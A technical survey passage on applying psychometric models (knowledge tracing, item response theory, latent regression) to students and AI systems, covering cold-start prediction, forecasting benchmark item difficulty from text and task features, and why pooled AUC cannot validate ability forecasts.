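| Castor | 58,939 | 17 | – | – | 0.760 | – |
| TIMSS | 757 | 23 | – | – | 0.695 | – |
| ECPE | 2,922 | 28 | – | – | 0.681 | – |
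| Fractions | 536 | 20 | – | – | 0.666 | – |

Giving each item its own weight produced the largest improvement over performance factors analysis, adding 0.07 on ASSISTments and 0.09 on Berkeley. Skill labels alone are therefore a poor substitute for item difficulties on these two platforms. On Fractions, however, a model with the student and eight carefully specified skills reached 0.664, almost as good as the Rasch model with a separate difficulty for every item. Letting features interact made little difference on any dataset.

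Another model reached 0.819 on ASSISTments by adding the school, the teacher, the type of assignment and the student's first action on the item (an answer or a hint request). The platform records that action during the attempt, so a forecast made beforehand couldn't use it. The fairer figure for what the features can predict is therefore 0.759, which is still higher than the 0.743 that Vie and Kashima quote for a neural network on the same data.

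These figures are weak evidence about new students. Vie and Kashima write that they divided the entries into training and test sets, but elsewhere they write that the test students were totally new. If they divided the entries, most test students also had answers in the training data.

### What the models predict for a new student

A student who has never answered anything has N, W and F all at zero, so the terms that record practice drop out of every formula:

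| Model | Prediction for a new student |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | P(correct) = L₀(1 − S) + (1 − L₀)G |
| Additive factors | log-odds = θ + Σₖ βₖ, with θ at its prior mean |
| Performance factors | log-odds = Σₖ βₖ |
| Knowledge Tracing Machine, d = 0 | ψ(p) = μ + weight of the item + weights of its skills + weight of the student, with the last at its prior mean |

The forecast for a new student depends only on the item and its skills, because the student's weight is the population average. In the 14-feature example, attempts 1 and 6 are both a student's first attempt at item 2, and they differ only in the two columns that identify the student. If neither student had answers in the training data, both would get the same forecast.

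Students' forecasts can differ once they have a history of answers. Suppose that in performance factors analysis β₂ = 0.4 and β₃ = −0.2, each success adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and each failure subtracts 0.1. Every new student then has log-odds of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on item 3, or a 55% chance of answering correctly. By the fifth attempt in the example, student 2 has two successes and two failures on skill 2 and one failure on skill 3, which gives log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance.

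The school and teacher columns work like the facts in a latent regression. They allow different forecasts for new students from different schools, but not for two new classmates.

More elaborate models have the same limitation. Deep knowledge tracing, the best-known neural version, reads a student's answers in order and updates a list of numbers after each one, but the list starts with the same values for every student. *Beyond ID Embeddings* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses much richer information about the items. A language model writes out the concepts, solution steps and likely errors for each exercise, and the method then looks up how the student did on earlier exercises with similar demands. It beat the best earlier methods on all three datasets tested, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88 against 0.82 to 0.84. But it represents the student as a weighted sum over past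 answers, which is empty for a student with none, and the paper notes that the method is "not response-free".

### Experiments with new students

In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly predictions improve as students practise a skill. They used recent ASSISTments data, published with *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), and kept only the four most practised skills and the students with at least eight attempts on a skill. That left 4,743 students and nearly 400,000 answers. They divided the students into five groups and predicted each group's answers with models trained on the other four, so no test student's answers were in the training data.

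The table gives the AUC by attempt, averaged over the four skills. Dynamic key-value memory networks are neural networks that keep a separate memory for each of several concepts.

| Model | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.741 |
| Performance factors analysis | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.688 | 0.737 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
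| Dynamic key-value memory networks | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.759 |

The two traditional models do no better than guessing on the first attempt, as their formulas imply, because within one skill they give every student the same forecast and so can't rank them. The figures slightly below 0.5 are probably a side effect of combining the five groups. If one group is weak, the other four are stronger than average, so the model trained on them slightly overestimates the weak group. A single answer then raises performance factors analysis from 0.498 to 0.657, a larger gain than it gets from the next six answers combined.

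The neural networks reach about 0.63 on the first attempt, but this doesn't show that they can assess a student with no earlier answers, because Zhang and colleagues count attempts separately for each skill and most students practised more than one. The four skills have 13,095 first attempts by 4,743 students, so at most 36% of these could be a student's first answer in the data. For the rest, the networks could use the student's answers on other skills, which the traditional models don't use. Most of the networks' advantage over the traditional models was gone by the third attempt.

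All four models also predicted fill-in-the-blank answers better than multiple-choice ones. Deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.808 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 0.695 on multiple-choice questions with one correct option. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students may guess more on multiple-choice questions, which would make each answer weaker evidence of what they know.

In *Cold Start Problem*, Bhattacharjee and Wayllace (2025) also tested models on students absent from the training data. They set aside five groups of ten students in each of three older ASSISTments datasets, trained three neural models on everyone else, and measured accuracy as the new students answered more questions. On two of the datasets, the accuracy of deep knowledge tracing started between 0.45 and 0.60 and rose to about 0.75 by the 20th question.

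The study first measures predictions after three questions, so it provides less evidence about brand-new students than its title suggests. Results from groups of ten students are also noisy, and the paper names the attention-based model as the best early on in its abstract but the memory network in its conclusion. It includes no logistic model, so we can't tell whether the neural networks predict better than a simpler model would.

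The physics data show more clearly how much a student's own answers help predict their later ones. Chi and colleagues left out one student at a time, trained on the other 63, and predicted the missing student's steps. The additive factors model had a typical error of 0.461, compared with 0.417 for the model that separately counted successes, failures and steps the student was told. Both could count the new student's practice, but only the second used the results. Chi and colleagues left the harder problem of predicting new students on new steps for future work.

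### A new course instead of a new student

"Cold start" can also mean that the course is new. Schmucker and Mitchell (2022), in *Transferable Student Performance Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, studied this case with five primary-school mathematics courses and over 47,000 students. Ordinary knowledge-tracing models need a weight for each question or skill, which nobody can estimate before students have taken the course. Schmucker and Mitchell removed those weights and kept features that exist in any course, such as the student's total right and wrong answers, response times, and experts' difficulty ratings of the questions. They tested the model on each course after training it on the other four.

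| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict a correct answer | – | 68.3% | 0.500 |
| General features only | Other four courses | 71.9% | 0.689 |
| Performance factors analysis | Same course | 71.6% | 0.707 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Same course | 71.8% | 0.709 |
| Best logistic model | Same course | 76.4% | 0.795 |

Schmucker and Mitchell's general model is about as accurate as the two classic models, which had training data from thousands of students in the new course, but its AUC is about 0.02 lower. It is far behind the best logistic model, mostly because it lacks item difficulties. When Schmucker and Mitchell trained the general features and the question weights together on data from the same course, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.794. Of the general features they added one at a time, the experts' difficulty ratings helped most, raising the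 AUC by only 0.011.

The weights on past performance transferred well. A general model trained on one course and tested on another had an AUC only 0.006 to 0.022 lower than one trained on the test course itself. So right and wrong answers predict the next answer in a similar way across these courses. But each forecast in this experiment used the student's full history up to that point.

Other authors use the term for a shortage of training data. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (*CLST*, 2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to predict a student's answers from a written list of that student's past results. They trained it on data from only 8 to 64 students, and it outperformed every other model they tried. It still needed past results from each student whose answers it predicted.

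### AI systems with fixed weights

Answering benchmark questions doesn't change a language model's weights, and evaluators normally start each item with a fresh context, so the model has no record of earlier items. Shuffling the items would therefore change its answers only by chance. Knowledge-tracing models assume that the answerer changes while working through the items, so an analyst who applies them unchanged to a language model will get misleading forecasts.

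The problem is clearest in the additive factors model. For the definition of kinetic energy, Chi and colleagues estimated that each practice opportunity added 0.011 to a student's log-odds of a correct answer. Suppose all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified required one skill, and a system had a 50% chance of solving the first. With the same learning rate, the model would give it an over 99% chance of solving the last. If the analyst instead estimated the learning rate, γ, from AI results with the items in random order, it should be close to zero, and the model would reduce to an ordinary item response model with skill labels.

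In Bayesian knowledge tracing, T has to be zero. With T = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the model always includes some chance that the system has just learned the skill, so even after an endless run of failures it would predict a 28% chance of success, compared with 20% for a pure guess. With T = 0, the model estimates from a system's answers whether the system has the skill, and the order of the answers doesn't matter.

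The success and failure counts in performance factors analysis are still useful, but only as evidence of the system's existing ability. A system that has failed nine of ten Rust problems will probably fail the next one, because it was bad at Rust from the start. If the analyst keeps separate counts for each skill, those failures can lower the forecast for Rust without lowering it for Python.

However, the formula handles large amounts of this evidence badly, because each success adds the same amount to the log-odds no matter how many came before. For example, a system with a 90% chance of answering each item correctly would average 90 successes and 10 failures on 100 items. With the physics tutor's weights, 0.083 for a success and −0.214 for a failure, these counts alone contribute about 5.3 logits, which corresponds to a 99.5% chance, and the contribution keeps growing as the test goes on.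 Using the logarithm of the counts, which fitted the physics data better, slows the growth but doesn't generally stop it. An estimate of a fixed ability should settle down as answers accumulate. The posterior distribution of θ in an item response model does this, so there is little reason to prefer the counts for a system that doesn't learn.

Learning terms would make sense for a system that changes between items, such as an agent whose scaffold saves notes from each task and retrieves them in later ones. The agent may do better on its tenth task in a codebase than on its first because of those notes, and the number of earlier tasks then measures practice, as it does for a student. Its score also depends on the order of the tasks and on what was in its memory when the test began. The same applies to a lesser degree when an evaluator puts many items into one long conversation.

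A model's ability changes between checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in its training, but the benchmark items usually don't cause the change. It would therefore make more sense to count the amount of training on a skill than the number of benchmark items attempted. Reinforcement learning is closer to tutoring, because the model attempts a task, gets a reward and changes as a result. Hofmann and colleagues needed no learning term, because they estimated ability again at each checkpoint.

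None of this helps with a system that has just come out, because its counters are all at zero, like a new student's.

### Uses of knowledge tracing on AI systems

No published study seems to have fitted a knowledge-tracing model to an AI system's benchmark answers, although similar work may exist under another name. Abdelrahman and colleagues note that the "student" could in principle be an artificial agent, and they suggest that knowledge tracing could one day be used to tailor the training of machine-learning models.

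When language models appear in this literature, they usually trace what human learners know or imitate them. *FoundationalASSIST* gives a language model a student's past questions, answers and use of hints, and asks it to predict either whether the next answer will be correct or exactly what the student will write. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes systems in which a language model reads a tutoring conversation and identifies the skills the student has shown. *StudentSim* (2026) trains language models to answer as particular students would.

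*Beyond Scores* is probably the closest work on AI systems. Its table of the abilities each question requires is much like the skill columns in a Knowledge Tracing Machine. *Beyond Scores* has no learning term, which is appropriate for models with fixed weights.

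## Predicting which benchmark items AI systems find hard

Item features can save some of the work of calibrating a benchmark, as they do for exams. But the weights used to predict difficulty from those features have to come from the answers of AI systems instead of people.

### Amortized calibration

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted a formula that predicts a question's difficulty from its text, a method they call amortized calibration. The formula needs fitting only once, so the average work per question falls as the question bank grows.

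The data come from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a project that runs many language models on the same benchmarks. They cover 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, which include general knowledge tests, Thai exams and a safety test called AIR-Bench. Not every model answered every question, and questions answered by fewer than 30 models were dropped.

The method has five steps:

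1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of the question, feed both to Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and record the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers e₁, e₂, and so on.
2. Predict the question's difficulty as a weighted sum, b = w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, with the same weights for every question.
3. Put this b into the Rasch model and calculate the probability of each recorded answer, averaging over abilities from a standard normal distribution.
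4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded answers more probable, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.
5. For a new question, compute the embedding and apply the weights. No system has to answer it.

Step 2 is Fischer's linear logistic test model with embedding values in place of counts of mental operations. The analyst fits the weights directly to the whole response matrix, without estimating a separate difficulty for each question. A question with 150 recorded answers therefore influences the weights more than a question with 30.

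Truong and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for each of the 22 datasets and one set for all of them together. They compared the results with ordinary calibration, which estimates every difficulty separately. The two methods had similar AUCs, both on the data used for fitting and on held-out data. Their ability estimates also agreed about equally well with the language models' scores on the full datasets. Truong and colleagues reached the same conclusion using embeddings from a different language model, Mistral 7B.

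The agreement on the fitting data is weak evidence because a formula with 4,096 weights and a constant can usually reproduce any set of difficulties exactly if the dataset has no more than 4,097 questions. The held-out results are more convincing.

A high AUC also does not guarantee accurate ability estimates. The ordinary Rasch model, which gives each language model one ability across all 22 datasets, had an average AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers, but Truong and colleagues found that much of this came from differences in difficulty between questions rather than in ability between language models.

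Truong and colleagues also used the difficulty predictor to train a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty of its question was close to the target. The predicted difficulty of the test questions differed from the target by only 0.15 logits on average, but this gap would be just as small if the predictor were wrong. As a better test, they ran 35 language models on generated safety questions. For the eight models they had kept out of the calibration, ability estimates from the generated questions had a correlation of about 0.81 with estimates from the original ones, though eight models are too few to estimate this correlation precisely.

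### Features of coding tasks

Most HELM questions are short and self-contained. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on four benchmarks for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported issues in real Python projects. SWE-bench Pro has a similar format but is harder. In GSO, the agent must make a program run nearly as fast as an expert's version, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 it works at the command line.

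A coding task usually comes with a codebase, tests that decide whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution. Ge and colleagues turned these into two kinds of features:

- Embeddings of the task description together with the reference solution. They tried 17 language models for this and kept the best one.
- Ratings on 15 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easy it is to check the result. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the description, tests and solution. GPT-5.4 explored the codebase as an agent and rated that.

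They first estimated each task's difficulty by ordinary calibration, then fitted a weighted sum of the features to those difficulties, with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting to the training tasks. They also tried doing both steps at once, as Truong and colleagues did. With both kinds of features, this gave a slightly higher AUC on two benchmarks and a slightly lower one on the other two.

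Ge and colleagues held out a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted which agents would solve them. The agents' abilities were known from their results on the other tasks. The table gives the AUC of these predictions.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
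| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate regardless of the task. Its AUC is still well above 0.5 because the calculation pools all the agents, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The oracle is an ordinary item response model fitted to all the answers, including the ones it then predicts.

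Together, the two kinds of features close 54% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, 41% on SWE-bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench. These shares slightly understate how good the forecasts are, because the oracle has access to the answers and no real forecast could match it.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much each source of information adds to the ratings. Each row of the next table adds one source to those above it, and the predictor uses the 15 most useful ratings available at that point.

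| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + codebase | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The tests and the solution help a lot in predicting difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, and the solution helps most on GSO. This is probably because a two-line bug report may need a one-line fix or changes to a dozen files, and the description often doesn't show which. On Terminal-Bench, the description alone predicts difficulty nearly as well as all the inputs combined.

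The embedding results show the same thing. Embeddings of the task description alone, which is all that Truong and colleagues' method uses, reach an AUC of 0.755 on SWE-bench Verified. That is much closer to the baseline than to the oracle, so the method's close match with ordinary calibration on HELM doesn't carry over to these tasks. Adding the reference solution raises the AUC to 0.824. Benchmark developers have the solutions and tests, but some don't release them to outsiders.

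The choice of rater can also affect the predictions. When Ge and colleagues had other language models rate the description, tests and solution, the AUC on GSO ranged from 0.701 to 0.804. On the other three benchmarks it varied by at most 0.02.

### From new tasks to a new benchmark

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Ge and colleagues then trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth.

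| Method | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The best AUC on SWE-bench Pro falls from 0.763 to 0.696, and on GSO from 0.787 to 0.743. The comparison isn't exact, because this experiment left out agents whose language model or scaffold didn't appear in the training benchmarks. Ge and colleagues call the predicted difficulties "a coarse first estimate" to refine once some agents have attempted the tasks.

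Adding embeddings to the ratings now makes the predictions worse. The embeddings probably pick up features that predict difficulty only within one benchmark, such as which software project a task belongs to, whereas a rating of how much specialist knowledge a task needs means roughly the same thing in every benchmark.

Besides the drop in AUC, someone scoring a new system on a new benchmark has to deal with errors in the average predicted difficulty, which shift the ability estimate by about the same amount. Suppose the features predict an average difficulty of b = 0 for the new tasks, but the true average is b = 1. If the system solves half of the tasks it attempts, the analyst will estimate its ability at about 0, when it is really about 1. Running more tasks doesn't help, because they all share the error.

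Errors on individual tasks are less serious, since they largely cancel over a hundred tasks. The shared error should also be small when the new tasks come from a benchmark that already has results, because the calibrated tasks show how hard that benchmark is in general. A wholly new benchmark has no calibrated tasks to show this. The shared error doesn't change the order of the predictions, so it doesn't affect the AUC and is additional to the AUC's fall to 0.696.

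The remedy is to run some systems of known ability on the new benchmark. If they solve fewer tasks than the features predict, the analyst can raise all the predicted difficulties by the same amount. Ge and colleagues estimate that an average run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, or $0.70 to $1 per task. By the rough calculation used earlier for exam items, features that explain half the variance in difficulty provide about as much information as five answers per item. Five runs would cost at most $2,500 and would also correct the overall level of difficulty, which the features can't do. Predicted difficulties are therefore most useful where runs are much more expensive, or where the tasks are still drafts.

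### Similar text, different answers

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* gives another reason to be careful with embeddings. For pairs of questions, it compares the cosine similarity of their embeddings with the tetrachoric correlation of their right-or-wrong scores. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and tetrachoric correlation measures how strongly success on one question goes with success on the other. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.99, the correlations ranged from −1 to +1, so questions with very similar embeddings could have unrelated or even opposite patterns of answers.

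Embeddings could still predict difficulty despite this finding. Cosine similarity uses the whole embedding, which may mostly reflect topic and wording, whereas a fitted formula can put large weights on the few directions that correlate with difficulty. Two questions can also be equally hard even though different systems solve them, so the finding matters more for predicting which systems will solve a question than for predicting how many will.

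Some of the extreme correlations are probably artefacts of small samples. Suppose 50 systems answer two easy questions, and 46 get both right, two miss only the first, and two miss only the second. The usual estimate of the tetrachoric correlation is then −1, because no system misses both. But if the answers were unrelated, we would expect only 0.08 systems to miss both, so finding none is almost no evidence of a negative correlation.

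A question can also appear hard because it is faulty. Under the Rasch model, no two questions should be negatively correlated, because a more able system is more likely to get each of them right. In its chapter *Models*, Stanford AIMS Lab describes a study that used negative correlations and related signs to look for errors in nine benchmarks. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions in a benchmark were invalid. Some had wrong answer keys, and in other cases the grader treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. An embedding of the question's text can't capture these errors, because they are in the key or the grading software.

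But faulty questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to the textbook, repeatedly removing the most inconsistent questions typically cuts the share of negative correlations from about 23% to under 2%, but also removes about half the questions. Many of those removed are probably sound but test a different skill from the rest.

### Forecasting scores from a description

A developer may want to know how hard a benchmark will be before writing any of its questions. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can forecast a score from a description of the benchmark alone. Its dataset, EvalCast, contains 2,290 descriptions, each paired with a published score, from 1,519 papers. Each description covers the task, the data collection method, and the prompting and grading procedures, but omits the benchmark's name and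 all results. The forecasting model predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Forecaster | Mean error, 2023–2024 | Mean error, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for every benchmark | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of benchmarks with similar embeddings | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 is clearly better than the average, but its typical error of 15 points is too large for most purposes. If it forecasts 50%, the system could score 35% and fail most of the benchmark, or score 65% and pass most of it. Looking up benchmarks with similar embeddings barely beats the average, so similar wording is a poor guide to the difficulty of a whole benchmark too.

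Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's advantage. The 2025 papers appeared after its training data ended, and its error on them was about the same as on earlier papers. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 newly released results before search engines had indexed the papers. Its mean error was 15.0, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 when the average score was used as the forecast. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students each forecast 20 scores. Their mean error was 19.6, which was lower than that of the average-score forecast but higher than GPT-5's.

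Ranking works better than forecasting exact scores. Park and colleagues asked language models which of two parts of the same benchmark would get the higher score, with the tested model, prompting and grading held constant. GPT-5 did far better than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart, and it beat Qwen3-32B by nearly 20 percentage points. Such rankings might help a developer choose between two versions of a benchmark even when both predicted scores are wrong, but Park and colleagues didn't test whether they improve real decisions.

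In about a third of the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, the forecast was too close to the score from random guessing. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes build up when a task takes several dependent steps. This weakness is worrying for agentic benchmarks, where most tasks take many steps.

All the scores belong to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the most widely tested language models. Park and colleagues therefore forecast results for familiar systems on unfamiliar benchmarks. Forecasters newer than GPT-5 may do this better. Forecasts for a new system would have the added uncertainty of not knowing its ability.

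Near a score of 50%, a mean error of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits in the benchmark's difficulty. If the new system's ability has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples, and the two errors are independent, θ − b has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28. The middle 95% of expected scores then runs from about 8% to 92%, compared with 12% to 88% when the difficulty is known exactly. So before the system has answered anything, most of the uncertainty comes from its ability, and a better difficulty forecast would help only a little.

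### Human time and difficulty for AI

The time a task takes a skilled person is an obvious candidate for predicting its difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses it to measure ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. To find it, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, the analyst fits a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures:

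P(success) = σ(k(log H − log t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with log H as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Like Fischer's model, it assumes that the feature explains difficulty completely.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how well the time a task takes people matches its difficulty for AI. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to AI results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, without using human times. Across METR's 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with estimated difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. If we reverse the regression to predict difficulty from time, a task that takes people ten times as long is about 2.3 units harder for AI.

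An R² of 0.81 is higher than any in Peters and colleagues' review of exam questions. But METR's tasks range from single actions on a computer to long research projects, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to get. It is more difficult to predict which of two one-hour tasks an AI system will find harder.

Liu and colleagues used the fitted line to predict human times on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where people had sorted the tasks into four time bands, the median prediction rose from each band to the next. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time of the first human solution, but the R² was only 0.45. They left out the Cybench challenges that no AI system solved, because the model can't estimate their difficulty reliably. This may make the predictions look more accurate than they would be on the full benchmark,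 since the line would predict poorly for any challenge that people solve quickly but every AI system fails.

The method also can't predict how AI systems will do on a new benchmark, because they have to attempt the tasks before it can estimate human times from their results. Measuring human times directly is expensive, and language models do not yet estimate them well. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times from the task descriptions, the estimates varied too little on SWE-bench Verified and were too long on Cybench.

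A task's raw success rate depends on which systems attempted it, so it isn't a safe substitute for calibration either. A hard task that only strong systems have tried can look easy. On both benchmarks, human times predicted from raw success rates were too short. An item response model corrects for the systems' abilities, even when some results are missing. In Liu and colleagues' table, 51% of the cells had results. When they deleted 70% of those results, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

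How long a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI systems across a wide range of software tasks, but a weaker one among tasks of similar length. Truong and colleagues found that the computing power used to train a language model predicts its ability well. They speculate that a question is hard for a model when the model's training data contained little similar text, which might be one reason human time and AI difficulty diverge. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a quick task in an obscure programming language could be harder for an AI system than a long task in a popular one, even if the system does well on most long tasks.

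## Estimating ability from facts known before testing

Before anyone tests a new system, its developer already knows its size, how much text went into its training and which earlier models it builds on. Latent regression, which the opening section introduced, predicts ability from facts like these. Written out with its error term, it is

θ = κ₀ + κ₁x₁ + κ₂x₂ + … + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Each κ is the weight of one fact x, and ε is the part of the system's ability that the facts don't explain, like the residual in the model of item difficulty. The analyst estimates the weights and σ from systems that have already answered the items. The facts about a new system then give a predicted ability, with a typical error of σ.

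This error shrinks slowly as the facts improve. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 across systems and the facts explain 75% of its variance. The unexplained variance is 0.25, so σ is 0.5. If all the items have difficulty b = 0 and the facts predict θ = 0, the middle 95% of expected scores runs from 27% to 73%. With no facts, it runs from 12% to 88%.

### Group averages and individual scores

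Latent regression became a standard tool in large school surveys. The psychometrician Robert Mislevy and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know. Each pupil answers only a small part of the question pool, because answering all of it would take many hours. These answers are too few to score one pupil precisely, but the survey only needs to describe groups, such as all pupils of a certain age in one state.

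Background facts make the group estimates more accurate. Suppose the average ability is 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. Each pupil answers ten items, which gives a precision of about 2 by the earlier rough calculation. A pupil's estimated ability lies between the value estimated from the answers alone and the mean of the prior. If the analyst uses one prior for everybody, centred on 0, the estimates average about 0.32 in group A and −0.32 in group B, so the gap appears to be 0.64 logits instead of 1. If the regression includes the group, each pupil's estimate moves towards the mean of that pupil's own group, and the analyst recovers the full gap.

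The same adjustment makes estimates more accurate on average, but it would be unfair in an individual's exam result because some pupils would get lower marks because of their parents' education. If a pupil from each group gives answers that point to θ = 0, the regression estimates an ability of 0.22 for the pupil from group A and −0.22 for the pupil from group B. NAEP doesn't report scores for individual pupils. It draws several random values, called plausible values, from each pupil's posterior distribution, and researchers use them to calculate results for groups.

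Fairness is less of a concern with language models, but an evaluator of a new system wants the kind of individual estimate that NAEP doesn't publish. The errors ε largely cancel in an average over hundreds of systems, but the estimate for a single system keeps its full error.

### Ability from training compute

The simplest version for AI systems uses one fact, the amount of computation in a model's training. For most language models, this is about six operations per parameter per training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

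Truong and colleagues, whose work on predicting question difficulty covered 172 language models, found compute figures for 67 of them and fitted

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ log(compute).

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits to the predicted ability. The formula has no error term, so it assumes that the facts fully determine ability, as Fischer's model does for difficulty. For example, it gives Falcon 40B and Falcon 40B Instruct the same ability because their listed compute is the same, even though the Instruct model has had extra training to follow instructions.

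Truong and colleagues fitted the compute formula to 80% of the 67 models and used it to predict the answers of the rest. The AUC was 0.82 for held-out models on held-out questions and 0.84 on the data used for fitting. This looks excellent, since the ordinary Rasch model, which estimated each model's ability from that model's own answers, had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers. They conclude that the formula generalises well to unseen models.

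The compute figures in twelve rows of the published table are missing the factor of six, so Phi-3 14B is listed at 6.7 × 10²² operations instead of 4.0 × 10²³. If these figures were used in the fit, they probably made compute look like a slightly worse predictor than it is. The AUC of 0.82 has a more serious problem.

### Why AUC can't validate an ability forecast

As the opening section showed, changing a system's θ in the Rasch model doesn't change the order of its predictions, so an AUC calculated within one system depends only on the item difficulties. Truong and colleagues write that they computed AUC "for each model". If that means one AUC per language model, any value of θ, even a random one, would have given the same 0.82.

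Many studies instead pool the answers of all the systems before calculating AUC. The order of the predictions then depends partly on the systems' abilities, but usually much more on the items. Suppose three items have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. A strong system solves the first two, and a weak system solves only the first. The table gives the results of four forecasts of the two abilities.

| Forecast for the strong system | Forecast for the weak system | AUC within each system | Pooled AUC | Predicted successes (actual: 3) |
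| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.6 |

Giving both systems the same ability lowers pooled AUC by only 0.06. Even a forecast that ranks them in the wrong order gets 0.78, which would look respectable in a paper. The last forecast is two logits too high for both systems, so it predicts far too many successes, yet its AUC is perfect. Such a shared error is a particular risk with new systems, because a forecast based on older ones may be too low for all of them.

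A pooled AUC is some evidence for an ability forecast if it is clearly higher than the AUC of a baseline that uses the item difficulties but gives every system the same ability. But it can't be used to detect a shared error like the one in the last row. A more direct check is to test the new system fully and compare the forecast with the resulting ability or benchmark score. The average error means little on its own, so the analyst should also calculate the error from predicting the average for every system.

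Truong and colleagues report neither of these errors for their compute formula. The relationship between compute and ability is probably real, but an AUC of 0.82 doesn't show how accurately the formula predicts a new model's ability.

### Item response scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers often fit a separate curve for each benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the curve inside an item response model, so that compute predicts ability, and ability and question difficulty together predict the answers. Its main finding, as described in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science*, is that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of compute during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

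Giving each model one ability and each question one difficulty takes far fewer parameters than giving every combination of model and question its own number. For 50 models and 1,000 questions, it takes 1,050 parameters instead of 50,000. The abilities can also carry over from one benchmark to another if both measure the same thing.

The method also gets more information from each model by replacing right-or-wrong scores with probabilities. An analyst can often calculate the probability that a language model gives the correct answer, or estimate it from repeated attempts. A single right answer from a model with θ = 1 is compatible with almost any item difficulty, but if the model has a 73% chance of success, the difficulty must be about 0, because σ(1 − 0) ≈ 0.73.

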